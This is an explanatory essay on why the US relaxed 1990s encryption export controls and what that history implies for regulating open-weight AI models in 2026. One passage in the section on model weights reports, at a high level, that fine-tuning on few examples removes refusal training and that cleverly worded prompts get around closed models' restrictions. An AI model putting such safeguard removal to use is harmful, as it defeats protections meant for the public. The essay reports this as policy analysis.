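# Why the United States relaxed encryption export controls, and what that implies for open-weight AI models

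## Encryption, export controls and open-weight models: the background

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War and for several years afterward, US export law treated encryption as a weapon, and exporters of encryption equipment or software generally needed the State Department's permission. Between 1996 and 2000, the Clinton administration loosened the rules. By 2000, American companies could sell most encryption products around the world, and programmers could post encryption code on the internet for anyone to download.

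The episode has become a popular precedent in the dispute over open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. That dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model within one generation of the best American ones. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was soon considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Opponents of such measures often answer that Washington has tried to control software before and failed.

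### Keys and code

An encryption program uses a mathematical procedure (the algorithm) and a secret value (the key) to turn readable text (the plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like gibberish. A recipient with the right key can reverse the process. A toy version moves every letter forward through the alphabet by a secret number. With 3 as the key, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the number can find it in at most 25 tries.

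Real systems have vastly more possible keys. A computer stores a key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimated that a personal computer of 1992 could crack a message with a key of that length in a month or so. A 56-bit key multiplies the work by 2 to the 16th power, roughly 65,000, which turns the month into some 5,500 years on the same machine. Many machines working together can bring that down to something practical. They cannot do so at 128 bits, where a computer a billion times faster than the 1992 machine would still need about 26 quadrillion years. Strong encryption means encryption of this sort, which no attacker can break in practice by trying every key. (The arithmetic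 assumes a well-designed algorithm. A flaw in the design may let an attacker skip the search.)

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a case about a mathematician's encryption program, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court quoted a State Department official's concern that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the US government. The judges also noted that, besides keeping messages secret, encryption can show that nobody has altered a message and tie it to a particular sender. Banks and online shops need those functions as much as armies do.

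Encryption software comes in two forms, and the law has often treated them differently. Source code is a program as people write and read it, in a language such as C. Before a computer can run it, another program, called a compiler, translates it into object code, which consists of 0s and 1s. Software companies have traditionally sold object code and kept the source code secret, since anyone who has the source can study the program, change it and build a new version. Open-source programmers publish the source so that others can do this. Diffie and Landau pointed out that if encryption is stripped out of an operating system before export, a foreign programmer can put it back far more easily when the system is open-source than when it is closed.

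### What counts as an export

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without government permission, usually a license. The United States runs two main systems. The State Department controls arms and related items, which it names on the Munitions List. In the early 1990s that list included, as auxiliary military equipment, most software that could keep information secret, with exceptions for things such as cash machines. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR.

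Which department controlled a product mattered a great deal to its maker, and much of the later dispute over encryption concerned the differences between their rules. A munitions license required individual approval, and the exporter had to name the actual customer, which was awkward for companies that sold through resellers. Commerce could set broader rules by type of product and destination. It also considered foreign availability, meaning whether foreign suppliers would fill the gap left by a US ban. Diffie and Landau wrote that the munitions law made no provision for this, so officials could bar an export they judged militarily unwise, however easily the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

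The State Department's rules counted disclosing technical data to a foreign person as an export, even when both people were in the United States. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, maintained that he therefore needed a license to teach his encryption method, present it at a conference or post it to an online discussion group, as the Northern District of California recorded in 1996 in his case, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. Posting a file online raised the same problem because people abroad could download it. According to FindLaw's *United States Export Controls And The Internet*, the department's informal position at the time was that anyone putting encryption software on the internet had to set up the server to block users outside the country, or at least to keep them from the encryption files.

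When the Commerce Department took over export controls on most encryption at the end of 1996, it defined posting encryption code on the internet as an export. A programmer who put the code on an open website had exported it, even if nobody abroad downloaded it. The rules still did not cover the same code printed in a book.

Release to a foreigner inside the United States is now called a "deemed export". In *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the EAR, applies the term to source code and "technology" (roughly, the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item), but not to object code. An American engineer who shows controlled source code to a visiting foreign colleague may therefore need a license. BIS's guidance, *Deemed Exports*, exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees.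 Encryption software now has a narrower rule, under which a transfer inside the United States counts as an export only if it goes to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country.

The table lists the main steps of the liberalization. Most of the table's content comes from Diffie and Landau and from the court's opinion, and the last entry comes from the Federal Register (2000), the government's official journal of rules.

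| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the software maker RSA Data Security agree on quick export approval for two algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. |
| Early 1993 | The government proposes Clipper, an 80-bit encryption system with a built-in way for officials to decrypt. Few buyers want it. |
| End of 1996 | President Clinton moves nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's control to Commerce's. |
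| September 1998 | The administration eases exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits. |
| May 6, 1999 | The Ninth Circuit rules for Bernstein on free-speech grounds. It later withdraws the opinion. |
| September 16, 1999 | Vice President Al Gore announces that key length will largely cease to decide what companies may export. |
| January 14, 2000 | Commerce issues the new rules, with special provision for published source code. |
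| October 19, 2000 | Commerce extends the relief to publicly available object code that people can get free of charge. |

The government relaxed these controls but did not repeal them. Under BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, putting controlled encryption software online where people abroad can reach it still counts as an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfers.

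### Model weights, open and closed

A current AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. When someone types a question into a chatbot, software converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of calculations, and converts the result back into words. A computer sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's output, and they contain whatever the model has learned. The program that runs the calculations is comparatively short and of little use without the weights. Someone who has both needs only enough computing power to use the model.

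The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file on its own machines and sells access through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and get answers back. Every request passes through the developer's machines. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer can watch how people use the model, update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the service down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and users run it wherever they like.

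Two events from the summer of 2026 show how much control over an AI model depends on who holds its weights. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, two closed models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Fortune (2026) reported that they were back by early July. On July 27 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Neither Moonshot nor any government can remotely switch off the copies that people have since downloaded. Moonshot's license requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it, which lets the company sue those that don't comply but doesn't remove their copies.

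*Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that open-weight models have "no undo button". A copy of a weight file is complete and works exactly as the original does. It runs without contacting the developer, and its holder can pass it on to others. Deleting the original from the developer's website stops new downloads from that site, but it does not affect existing copies or stop people from sharing them.

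The developer also cannot rely on the restrictions it trained into the model before release. Many models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals by training the model further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users can also get around a closed model's restrictions with cleverly worded prompts, and thieves may steal its weights, but the developer can at least respond to the prompting tricks it discovers.

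The two camps agree that developers cannot take back weights once they are released, but disagree about what follows from that. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against broad restrictions. They conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later that weights "cannot be withdrawn" once released, and added that the company had never advocated a ban on open models.

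### The argument from encryption

Advocates of open weights each tend to use only part of the encryption precedent. A security professional cites the failure of the controls, a civil-liberties lawyer cites the court cases, and a trade association cites lost sales. The full argument has six premises.

1. **Software spreads whatever the law says.** People copy useful programs across borders faster than officials can stop them. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from an association of technology auditors and security staff, puts it as the impossibility of export controls on mathematics once researchers have published and competitors can rebuild the work.
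2. **Foreigners supplied it anyway.** Programmers and companies outside the United States offered encryption of their own, so American controls kept little from a determined buyer.
3. **Courts treated code as speech.** EFF, which took part in the litigation of the 1990s, credits it with helping to establish that the First Amendment protects software, and argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns.
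4. **Controls hurt domestic firms.** American companies lost business to foreign rivals and gained no security in return. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) brings a similar complaint against export controls on AI, that they miss their aims and impose serious costs.
5. **Release made people safer.** Strong encryption in ordinary products protected far more people than it endangered. The signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* expect something similar of open models, since defenders against cyberattacks need tools as capable as the attackers'.
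6. **Open weights resemble encryption in these respects.** They too are files, which anyone can copy, and developers in several countries make them.

The conclusion is that the United States should not restrict open weights, because restrictions would fail, be unlawful, or do more harm than good.

The sections below test each premise separately, because one can fail while others hold. Courts could strike down a ban on publishing weights even if the ban would have worked. Controls that only slow the spread of a file may still be worth having, depending on what a government does with the extra months. The first five premises are claims about what happened to encryption, which a historian could in principle settle, though some are weaker than their popularity suggests. The sixth applies that history to AI, and it combines several claims, because weights might spread as encryption did but differ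 from it in law or in the damage they can do.

Critics have challenged the comparison on both grounds. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights only instruct a machine. Amodei doubts that wide access to capable models necessarily favors defenders. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might use a model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

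People who cite the encryption precedent also seldom mention that applying it to closed models stretches it. Bernstein wanted to publish a program he had written. EFF's complaint in June 2026 concerned two closed models, whose weights Anthropic had never published, and the public lost access to a company's service. A right to publish a file and a right to use someone else's computer may both deserve protection, but the encryption cases were about publishing.

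## How the encryption controls worked and where they leaked

Suppose a California company wanted to sell an encrypted email program in Germany in 1995. It could sell the program at home with encryption of any strength, because no law limited the encryption that Americans could buy or use. To ship it abroad, the company first had to find out which federal department controlled the product, and then usually had to get that department's permission.

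### Getting a product out of the country

The program started out on the Munitions List. The company had to register with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, as did every firm that made encryption software, even if it never exported. It could then ask that office to transfer control of the product to the Commerce Department, a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress had ordered, State generally transferred products that used encryption only to check passwords or detect tampering, and mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. Products built solely for banking could use encryption of any strength.

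Only a narrow design qualified for the quick 40-bit route. The program had to use RSA Data Security's RC2 or RC4 algorithm and prevent users from altering the encryption or lengthening the key. State sent the company test data and a key, the company returned the encrypted data, and if the result was correct, the product moved to Commerce. Officials had published these conditions in a State Department newsletter, so they could change them without inviting public comment. Usually only the object code moved to Commerce, and the source code remained a munition.

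A company with a stronger product needed a munitions license. It had to name the customer and the intended use, and its sales contract had to bind the buyer to those terms. The State Department consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide its own cases, but the State Department had no deadline. It could refuse a license on broad grounds of national interest, and because some of its reasons were classified, an applicant might never learn them. Applicants had no independent body to appeal to.

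Companies complained of long waits, while the NSA maintained that it usually answered within a few weeks. Both were right, because the NSA started counting when the formal application arrived, after its staff had reviewed the design with the company and negotiated any changes. One firm told the National Research Council that it was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had predicted routine approval.

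The controls even covered software that contained no encryption, if it had an interface through which a customer could add some. One vendor was reluctant to build its software in separate modules because it feared that an internal interface between them would fail the review.

Some of this friction served the government's purpose. The National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials see and influence what companies were building. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would be able to read less in the long run. By those aims, a few leaks did not make the system a failure.

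### One browser, two strengths

Many companies avoided the license by weakening their products. Netscape, which made the Navigator web browser, sold a boxed version in the United States and Canada that could use 128-bit keys. People abroad could download the version on its website, so Netscape limited that version to 40-bit encryption. It still created a 128-bit key for each connection, but it sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the other 40.

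Americans could buy the stronger browser, but downloading the weak version was so much easier that it became far more common in the United States too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they took the trouble. The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls may well have slowed sales of encryption products inside the country. Diffie and Landau go further and argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. The controls had this large domestic effect, even though they placed no limit on domestic sales, because companies were reluctant to make, market and support two versions of each product.

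### What a 40-bit key was worth

In July 1998 EFF showed how little protection short keys gave by attacking the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit system that the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified information. For less than $250,000, EFF and its partners built a machine in which an ordinary personal computer directed a large array of custom chips. EFF said the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus, a chip company, said more than 92 billion. The times below are for a complete search at a round 90 billion keys a second.

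| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years |

The last figure is almost nine billion times the age of the universe. On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possibilities. In a contest run by RSA, EFF's machine had some luck and found the key after trying about a quarter of them, which took 56 hours. In January 1999, according to EFF (1999), the same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs on the internet together reached 245 billion keys a second and broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

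The 40-bit limit had looked weak well before that. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second. EFF's machine cost three times as much and was over 100,000 times faster. Most of that gain came from chips designed for this one job. Researchers had been designing such chips since the 1970s, so a rich government could presumably have had a similar machine long before EFF did.

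Encryption limited to a fixed key length gets weaker every year as computers get faster. Each time attackers' computers double in speed, a key in effect loses one bit. If that happens every 18 months, a key that takes a month to find in 1992 takes about 11 hours in 2001, while the personnel file it protects may still be sensitive. The National Research Council could find no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and took it to be a political compromise. Its committee recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the threshold periodically as technology advanced, Tech Monitor reported. The administration did not adopt the periodic increases. Customers had little reason to settle for short keys because, according to Diffie and Landau, very strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak encryption.

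The NSA had its own reason to dislike even 40-bit encryption. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. An agency can easily spend twelve seconds decrypting a message it already knows it wants, but not each of the millions it is sifting through. Weak encryption on even a few percent of the world's traffic would have seriously hampered this sifting, which helps explain why officials resisted longer keys that they could still have broken one at a time.

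### PGP and the printed page

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies were soon circulating abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license, and a grand jury in San Jose took up the case. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface chosen so that scanners could read it easily. The government did not challenge the book. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charges.

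Prosecutors gave no reason for not charging Zimmermann. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book influenced the decision, since a prosecution over the program would have looked odd while a university press was selling the same code. This is only a guess, but a reasonable one. Prosecutors would also have had to connect an export to Zimmermann personally, which would have been hard because anyone could have sent the free program overseas.

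In February 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. The department replied within three weeks that they did not (Richey, 1996, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*). Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. On appeal, the State Department (1994) upheld that classification, saying the code was "of such a strategic level" that it should remain under license. Karn lost a further appeal in June 1995 and went to court.

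The export controls exempted printed source code, even though retyping it into a computer took only a few days. In 1997, PGP's supporters exported the source code of PGP 5.0 as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and put the working program online. EFF used the same gap a year later. It published the complete design of its DES-cracking machine only on paper, because posting it online might have been a crime, and took orders for the book from anywhere in the world.

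There were other lawful ways around the controls. The National Research Council noted that an American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, source code included, and let the partner add the encryption. A foreign company could also buy an American company and get its products that way. The State Department's advice on internet posting would not have stopped foreigners who could read English. In a letter of March 1994, an official suggested that a server keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and display the current name in a public notice saying that the software was for US and Canadian use only.

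It is harder to tell how much these leaks hurt the NSA. The National Research Council thought free programs from the internet were less of a threat than their number suggested, because people use separate encryption programs less than encryption built into software they already have, and large companies were unlikely to rely on software without an established vendor. Anyone abroad who badly wanted PGP could get it, but an office worker in Frankfurt who used the encryption that came with an American browser was still limited to 40-bit keys.

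### The move to Commerce

Software companies had long wanted the Commerce Department to take over encryption controls, and on November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer. The White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy. But *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Executive Order 13026; Clinton, 1996) removed much of what had made Commerce attractive to the companies. Commerce normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but the order made this optional for encryption. Clinton had determined that exports could do harm even where foreigners sold comparable products, and that the government could not discuss the evidence publicly without exposing secrets. He also gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption exports, which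 added law enforcement concerns to decisions that had mainly involved intelligence and diplomacy.

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, now BIS) issued the detailed rules on December 30 in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996; 61 FR 68572). Exporters of the transferred products needed a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applied, and BXA withheld the usual exceptions. The EAR normally didn't cover software that anyone could get free of charge, or material from university courses and basic research, but these exclusions didn't apply to encryption software. A foreign product was normally exempt if only a small part of it came from the United States, but BXA allowed no such minimum for encryption. Companies could not send trial versions to foreign testers, or use the standing permission for mass-market software, until BXA had reviewed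 the product.

BXA also treated posting code online as an export unless the website owner took certain precautions. The site had to check that each computer requesting the file was in the United States, warn the user about the export rules, and make the user acknowledge the warning. BXA could approve other precautions in writing.

BXA turned the distinction that had defeated Karn into a formal rule. It left printed source code uncontrolled but continued to control the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM, and it reserved the right to control scannable print later. BXA argued that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity" to scramble information, regardless of any ideas the software might also express. This argument works better for object code than for source code, which people can read as well as compile and run. It also explains why officials were concerned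 enough about a book in a scanner-friendly typeface to mention it.

Parts of the process became easier. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review, and the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) told license applicants to allow 40 days. But BXA described the transfer as a continuity of controls, and according to Diffie and Landau, the staff who handled encryption moved from State along with the work. Under a memorandum that Clinton (1996) signed with the order, encryption would return to the Munitions List, where the law allowed, if Congress passed a new export statute that proved too weak to control it.

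### Strong encryption with a spare key

While the administration kept its limits on key length, it also sought a way for officials to obtain the keys. If they could, the length of a key would no longer matter to them.

The first attempt was Clipper, a chip for secure telephones that the government announced in early 1993. EFF's machine would have needed some 425,000 years to try every key of Clipper's 80-bit algorithm. But federal agencies would hold each chip's key in separate parts, which they could combine to decode a suspect's calls. The government adopted the system as a federal standard in 1994 but couldn't persuade private buyers to use it, because by then people could get strong encryption software that didn't give the government access. Researchers also found serious flaws in the mechanism meant to give officials access. The administration had dropped the chip by 1996.

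The second attempt used the export rules as an incentive. For two years from January 1, 1997, a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop or sell products with key recovery. This was a new name for much the same idea as key escrow, a term that Diffie and Landau remark had acquired a bad name. The holder of the spare key no longer had to be a federal agency, and could be part of the customer's own organization if the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) approved. The company had to file a business plan, which BXA expected to take 40 hours to write, and report on its progress every six months to keep its permission. It could export products that already had key recovery with keys of any length.

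BXA's technical conditions required that the encryption stay switched off until officials could recover the key, and that they be able to recover it without the user's knowledge. The product also had to give officials access to messages it received, so the messages of someone who avoided key recovery could still be read if they went to someone who used it. *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), from the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), called the plan a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards. CDT was a committed opponent, but a German bank that didn't share its politics could still wonder why it should pay for a product designed to let American officials read its messages.

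The offer was also becoming less attractive. During its two years, the record for publicly breaking a DES message fell from several months to 56 hours. Companies were making a burdensome promise in return for permission to sell encryption that a nonprofit group could break. Diffie and Landau report that users around the world had by then come to expect 128-bit keys. In September 1998, with three months of the offer left, the administration announced that it would allow 56-bit exports without the promise.

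### Relief by sector

By then the government had begun to allow some customers strong encryption because of who they were. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes the changes. In May 1997 Commerce agreed to approve products of any key length designed specifically for financial transactions. The 1998 changes extended the banks' favorable treatment to insurance companies, health and medical users and, with some limits on use, online merchants. American companies could send encryption of any strength to their own subsidiaries, except in countries under embargo. Each product still needed a one-time government review.

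Browser makers built these categories into their software. Netscape and Microsoft shipped international browsers that contained 128-bit encryption but left it off by default. When a user visited a website, the browser checked the site's digital certificate, an electronic identity document. If the certificate showed that the site belonged to an approved institution, such as a bank, the browser switched to the stronger encryption. Otherwise it used the weaker kind. The strong encryption code was therefore already on foreign computers, and the export rules now governed when it would run.

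The administration also announced plans for an FBI-run technical center to help federal, state and local police deal with encryption in investigations, as some of the officials who had wanted access to all encryption keys prepared to work without it.

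## Encryption made outside the United States

American software companies told Congress throughout the 1990s that the controls achieved little, because customers abroad could buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers. Researchers tested part of that claim by counting foreign encryption products.

### Counting foreign products

Trusted Information Systems (TIS), an American security company, started a list of encryption products in April 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones. Lance Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University who had worked on the TIS survey, helped update the foreign part of the list in 1999. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) lists 805 products from 35 countries, with the most from Britain (139) and Germany (104). Hoffman and his colleagues asked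 for information on newsgroups and mailing lists for cryptographers and security engineers, and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, but they found most of the new entries with web search engines.

At least 167 of the 805 products, about one in five, used one of five well-known algorithms that allow keys longer than 56 bits. This count is more useful than the total because American companies could also export 56-bit products by June 1999, so foreign products that used ordinary DES no longer had longer keys than American exports.

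Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group that opposed the controls, helped pay for the survey. That is a reason to read it carefully, but the products were real and anyone could look them up. A bigger limitation is that the survey counted every product equally, however many people used it. John Markoff of the New York Times pointed out at the time that it offered no evidence of how much people abroad used these products. Some of the growth since 1997 may also have come from a more thorough search. Mexico went from one product to six because the researchers discovered five from a single company, Seguridata, which had been in business since 1996.

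*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey during a later dispute over whether governments should require a way into encrypted products. Bruce Schneier, who wrote the textbook in the Karn case, gathered about 600 products by asking readers of his blog and newsletter for suggestions. The researchers found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores and web searches. Very few products from the 1999 list appeared on the new one.

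| Survey | Foreign products | American products | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS, December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 29 outside the US |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | 805 | not updated | 35 outside the US |
| Schneier and colleagues, 2016 | 546 | 304 | 55 in all |

The researchers could not assign a country to another 15 products in the 2016 survey. They thought the foreign total had fallen because people everywhere can download the same program over the internet, so fewer countries need their own. All three totals are minimums. Schneier's team said they could easily have found dozens more products if they had kept searching.

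### Why encryption was easy to copy

At least 123 of the strong foreign products in the 1999 survey, or around three quarters, used Triple DES. It was based on DES, an encryption standard that the US government had published in full. Triple DES runs DES three times with two or three different keys, for a total key length of 112 or 168 bits. A programmer with a working copy of DES therefore needed very little extra code to get strong encryption.

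Foreign cryptographers also designed their own algorithms. IDEA, a 128-bit algorithm used in at least 54 of the products, came from Switzerland, and CAST-128 came from Canada. In 1999, ten of the fifteen candidates in the US government's competition to replace DES came from outside the United States, and the eventual winner was Belgian.

Cryptographers publish their algorithms because no one has good reason to trust a design until others have tried to break it. The security is supposed to come from the key, so it should hold even if an eavesdropper knows everything else. A competent programmer can write a short program from the published description and check its results against published test values. A correct version of Triple DES written in Munich is as hard to break as one written in California.

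Small groups could therefore supply many users. In the mid-1990s two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote SSLeay, a free version of Netscape's system for secure web connections. It included the full-length keys that Netscape had to leave out of its international browser. Programmers elsewhere used it to build secure web servers, and at the end of 1998 it became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web later relied on. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Calgary, had people outside the United States do its cryptographic work so that it could ship with strong encryption from Canada. In Norway, Ståle Schumacher maintained an international edition of PGP.

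Foreign companies advertised their freedom from American export rules. The Estonian company Cybernetica promised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions." Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product for people whose American browsers had only 40-bit encryption because of those rules. It routed their web traffic through a separate program that used 128-bit encryption, so they could keep the browser.

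But a working algorithm is only part of a product. Users also need a way to obtain and check each other's keys, and a company that buys encryption for 10,000 employees wants technical support. Building a complete product and persuading people to switch to it take far more work than programming Triple DES.

### What Commerce and the NSA found

The government had studied the foreign market several years before Hoffman did. Industry had complained that the controls did nothing for national security and made it harder to compete, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*. In late 1994 Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, ordered a review. The Commerce Department and the NSA finished it in July 1995 and released a censored version the following January. Banisar (1996) circulated the press release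 and executive summary in *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which was suing for the full text.

NSA analysts obtained 28 foreign encryption programs from 22 producers in ten countries. Twenty-one were supposed to use DES, and the other seven used the makers' own algorithms. The analysts found that some were less secure than advertised, but the public version of their findings omits how many and what was wrong with them. Hoffman's team later judged foreign and American products comparable on average, based on products that one of the team's member organizations had bought or downloaded over the years. The team also found poor products in both groups, which is consistent with the NSA's findings. The NSA was better qualified to find hidden weaknesses, but it had an interest in making foreign encryption look bad, and nobody outside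 the government could check its results.

The study found that American companies made about 75% of the general-purpose software on sale abroad, such as word processors and databases. All the general-purpose products with encryption that it identified were American. Foreign companies competed mainly in specialist security software, with Britain, Germany and Israel the strongest. Customers usually had to buy this software directly from the manufacturer, and local firms had an advantage because they could work closely with their customers. Encryption software of all kinds made up only 1% to 3% of the software market.

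American embassies in 31 countries asked about the effect of the controls. Sources in 14 said that the controls limited American companies' market share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect. In Denmark, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the American share had reportedly fallen, and sources there blamed the controls. Only one of the American companies questioned for the study could give specific examples of losing a sale to a foreign rival because Washington had refused a license.

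Both sides could cite these results. Foreign encryption existed, and some customers preferred it even when it was weaker than advertised, because they had no way to test it. But American companies had almost no foreign competition in the programs that most office workers used every day. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told senators in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996) that the controls had had minimal effect on makers of such software "so far". He also warned that foreign companies would eventually fill the gap if American ones could not meet the growing demand for strong encryption.

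### The allies

Reinsch later told the Senate that export controls "without a multilateral approach have little chance of success". The administration knew that American controls would matter less and less if other producing countries let their companies sell freely, and it spent two years trying to persuade them not to.

The main forum for coordinating export controls was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that agreed on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Each country applied the list through its own laws and decided which exports to approve. Until the end of 1998, an exemption for mass-market software, written in 1991, let members export encryption of any strength if it was sold widely enough. The United States did not use the exemption for encryption, but its allies could, and American officials called it a loophole.

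On December 3, 1998, at a meeting in Vienna, the members replaced it. They removed controls on all encryption up to 56 bits and on mass-market products up to 64 bits. Encryption above those limits was generally controlled, including mass-market software that had previously been exempt. In the USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), David Aaron, President Clinton's envoy on encryption, said the agreement went "a long way toward leveling the playing field".

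Five days later, the German economics ministry announced the same agreement as a relaxation of controls. In a statement translated by Kuner (1998) in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, the ministry noted that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for products with key recovery. It added that the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless all the members agreed to renew it. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters* also described the changes as significant relaxations. But the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees technical standards for the internet, deplored the new limits in its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998).

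They were emphasizing different parts of the deal, which freed 56-bit hardware from a control but allowed a new one on 128-bit mass-market software. Governments gained the power to review stronger products but did not have to refuse them, and Reinsch acknowledged that most members' policies allowed exports above 64 bits. The agreement also kept the exemption for software in the "public domain", meaning software that people could pass on without restriction, so the new limits barely affected programs like SSLeay and PGP, which had already been the hardest to control.

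In May 1999, Attorney General Janet Reno wrote to her German counterpart, Herta Däubler-Gmelin, that distribution over the internet would make Wassenaar's controls "immaterial" unless governments dealt with it. Telepolis' *USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet* published the letter. An adviser at the German economics ministry would not confirm that the letter existed, but said Germany could not meet such a demand because its policy was based on the free availability of encryption. He suspected that the United States was using encryption controls at least partly as a tool of economic policy.

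On June 2, 1999, the German cabinet promised not to restrict the availability of encryption in Germany and to help German manufacturers compete abroad (*Announcement of German Government Crypto Policy*, translated by Kuner, 1999). The ministers accepted that criminals would use encryption more as it became easier to use, but said it had not yet caused serious problems for prosecutors. They asked for a report in two years.

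France had already changed its policy, a greater setback for Washington because the French system had been much closer to key recovery. A 1996 law allowed 40-bit encryption, but people who wanted longer keys had to deposit copies with an approved third party. On January 19, 1999, less than seven weeks after the Vienna meeting, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the government would raise the limit to 128 bits immediately and then free encryption completely. Blocman (1999) reported in *French Government Keen to Promote the Development of Internet in France* that the government considered the deposit system unsuitable and feared that France would become isolated from its main partners. Under Jospin's plan, courts would instead be able to order users to decrypt documents and punish those who refused (Praxagora, 1999).

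American companies soon worried about the European Union as a whole, telling Commerce that it might allow encryption to move freely among its members and to certain other countries. The administration had hoped that its allies would adopt stricter rules, but in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000), it mentioned the companies' concern and promised to keep up with looser rules so that American exporters would not be put at a disadvantage.

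### Availability and everyday use

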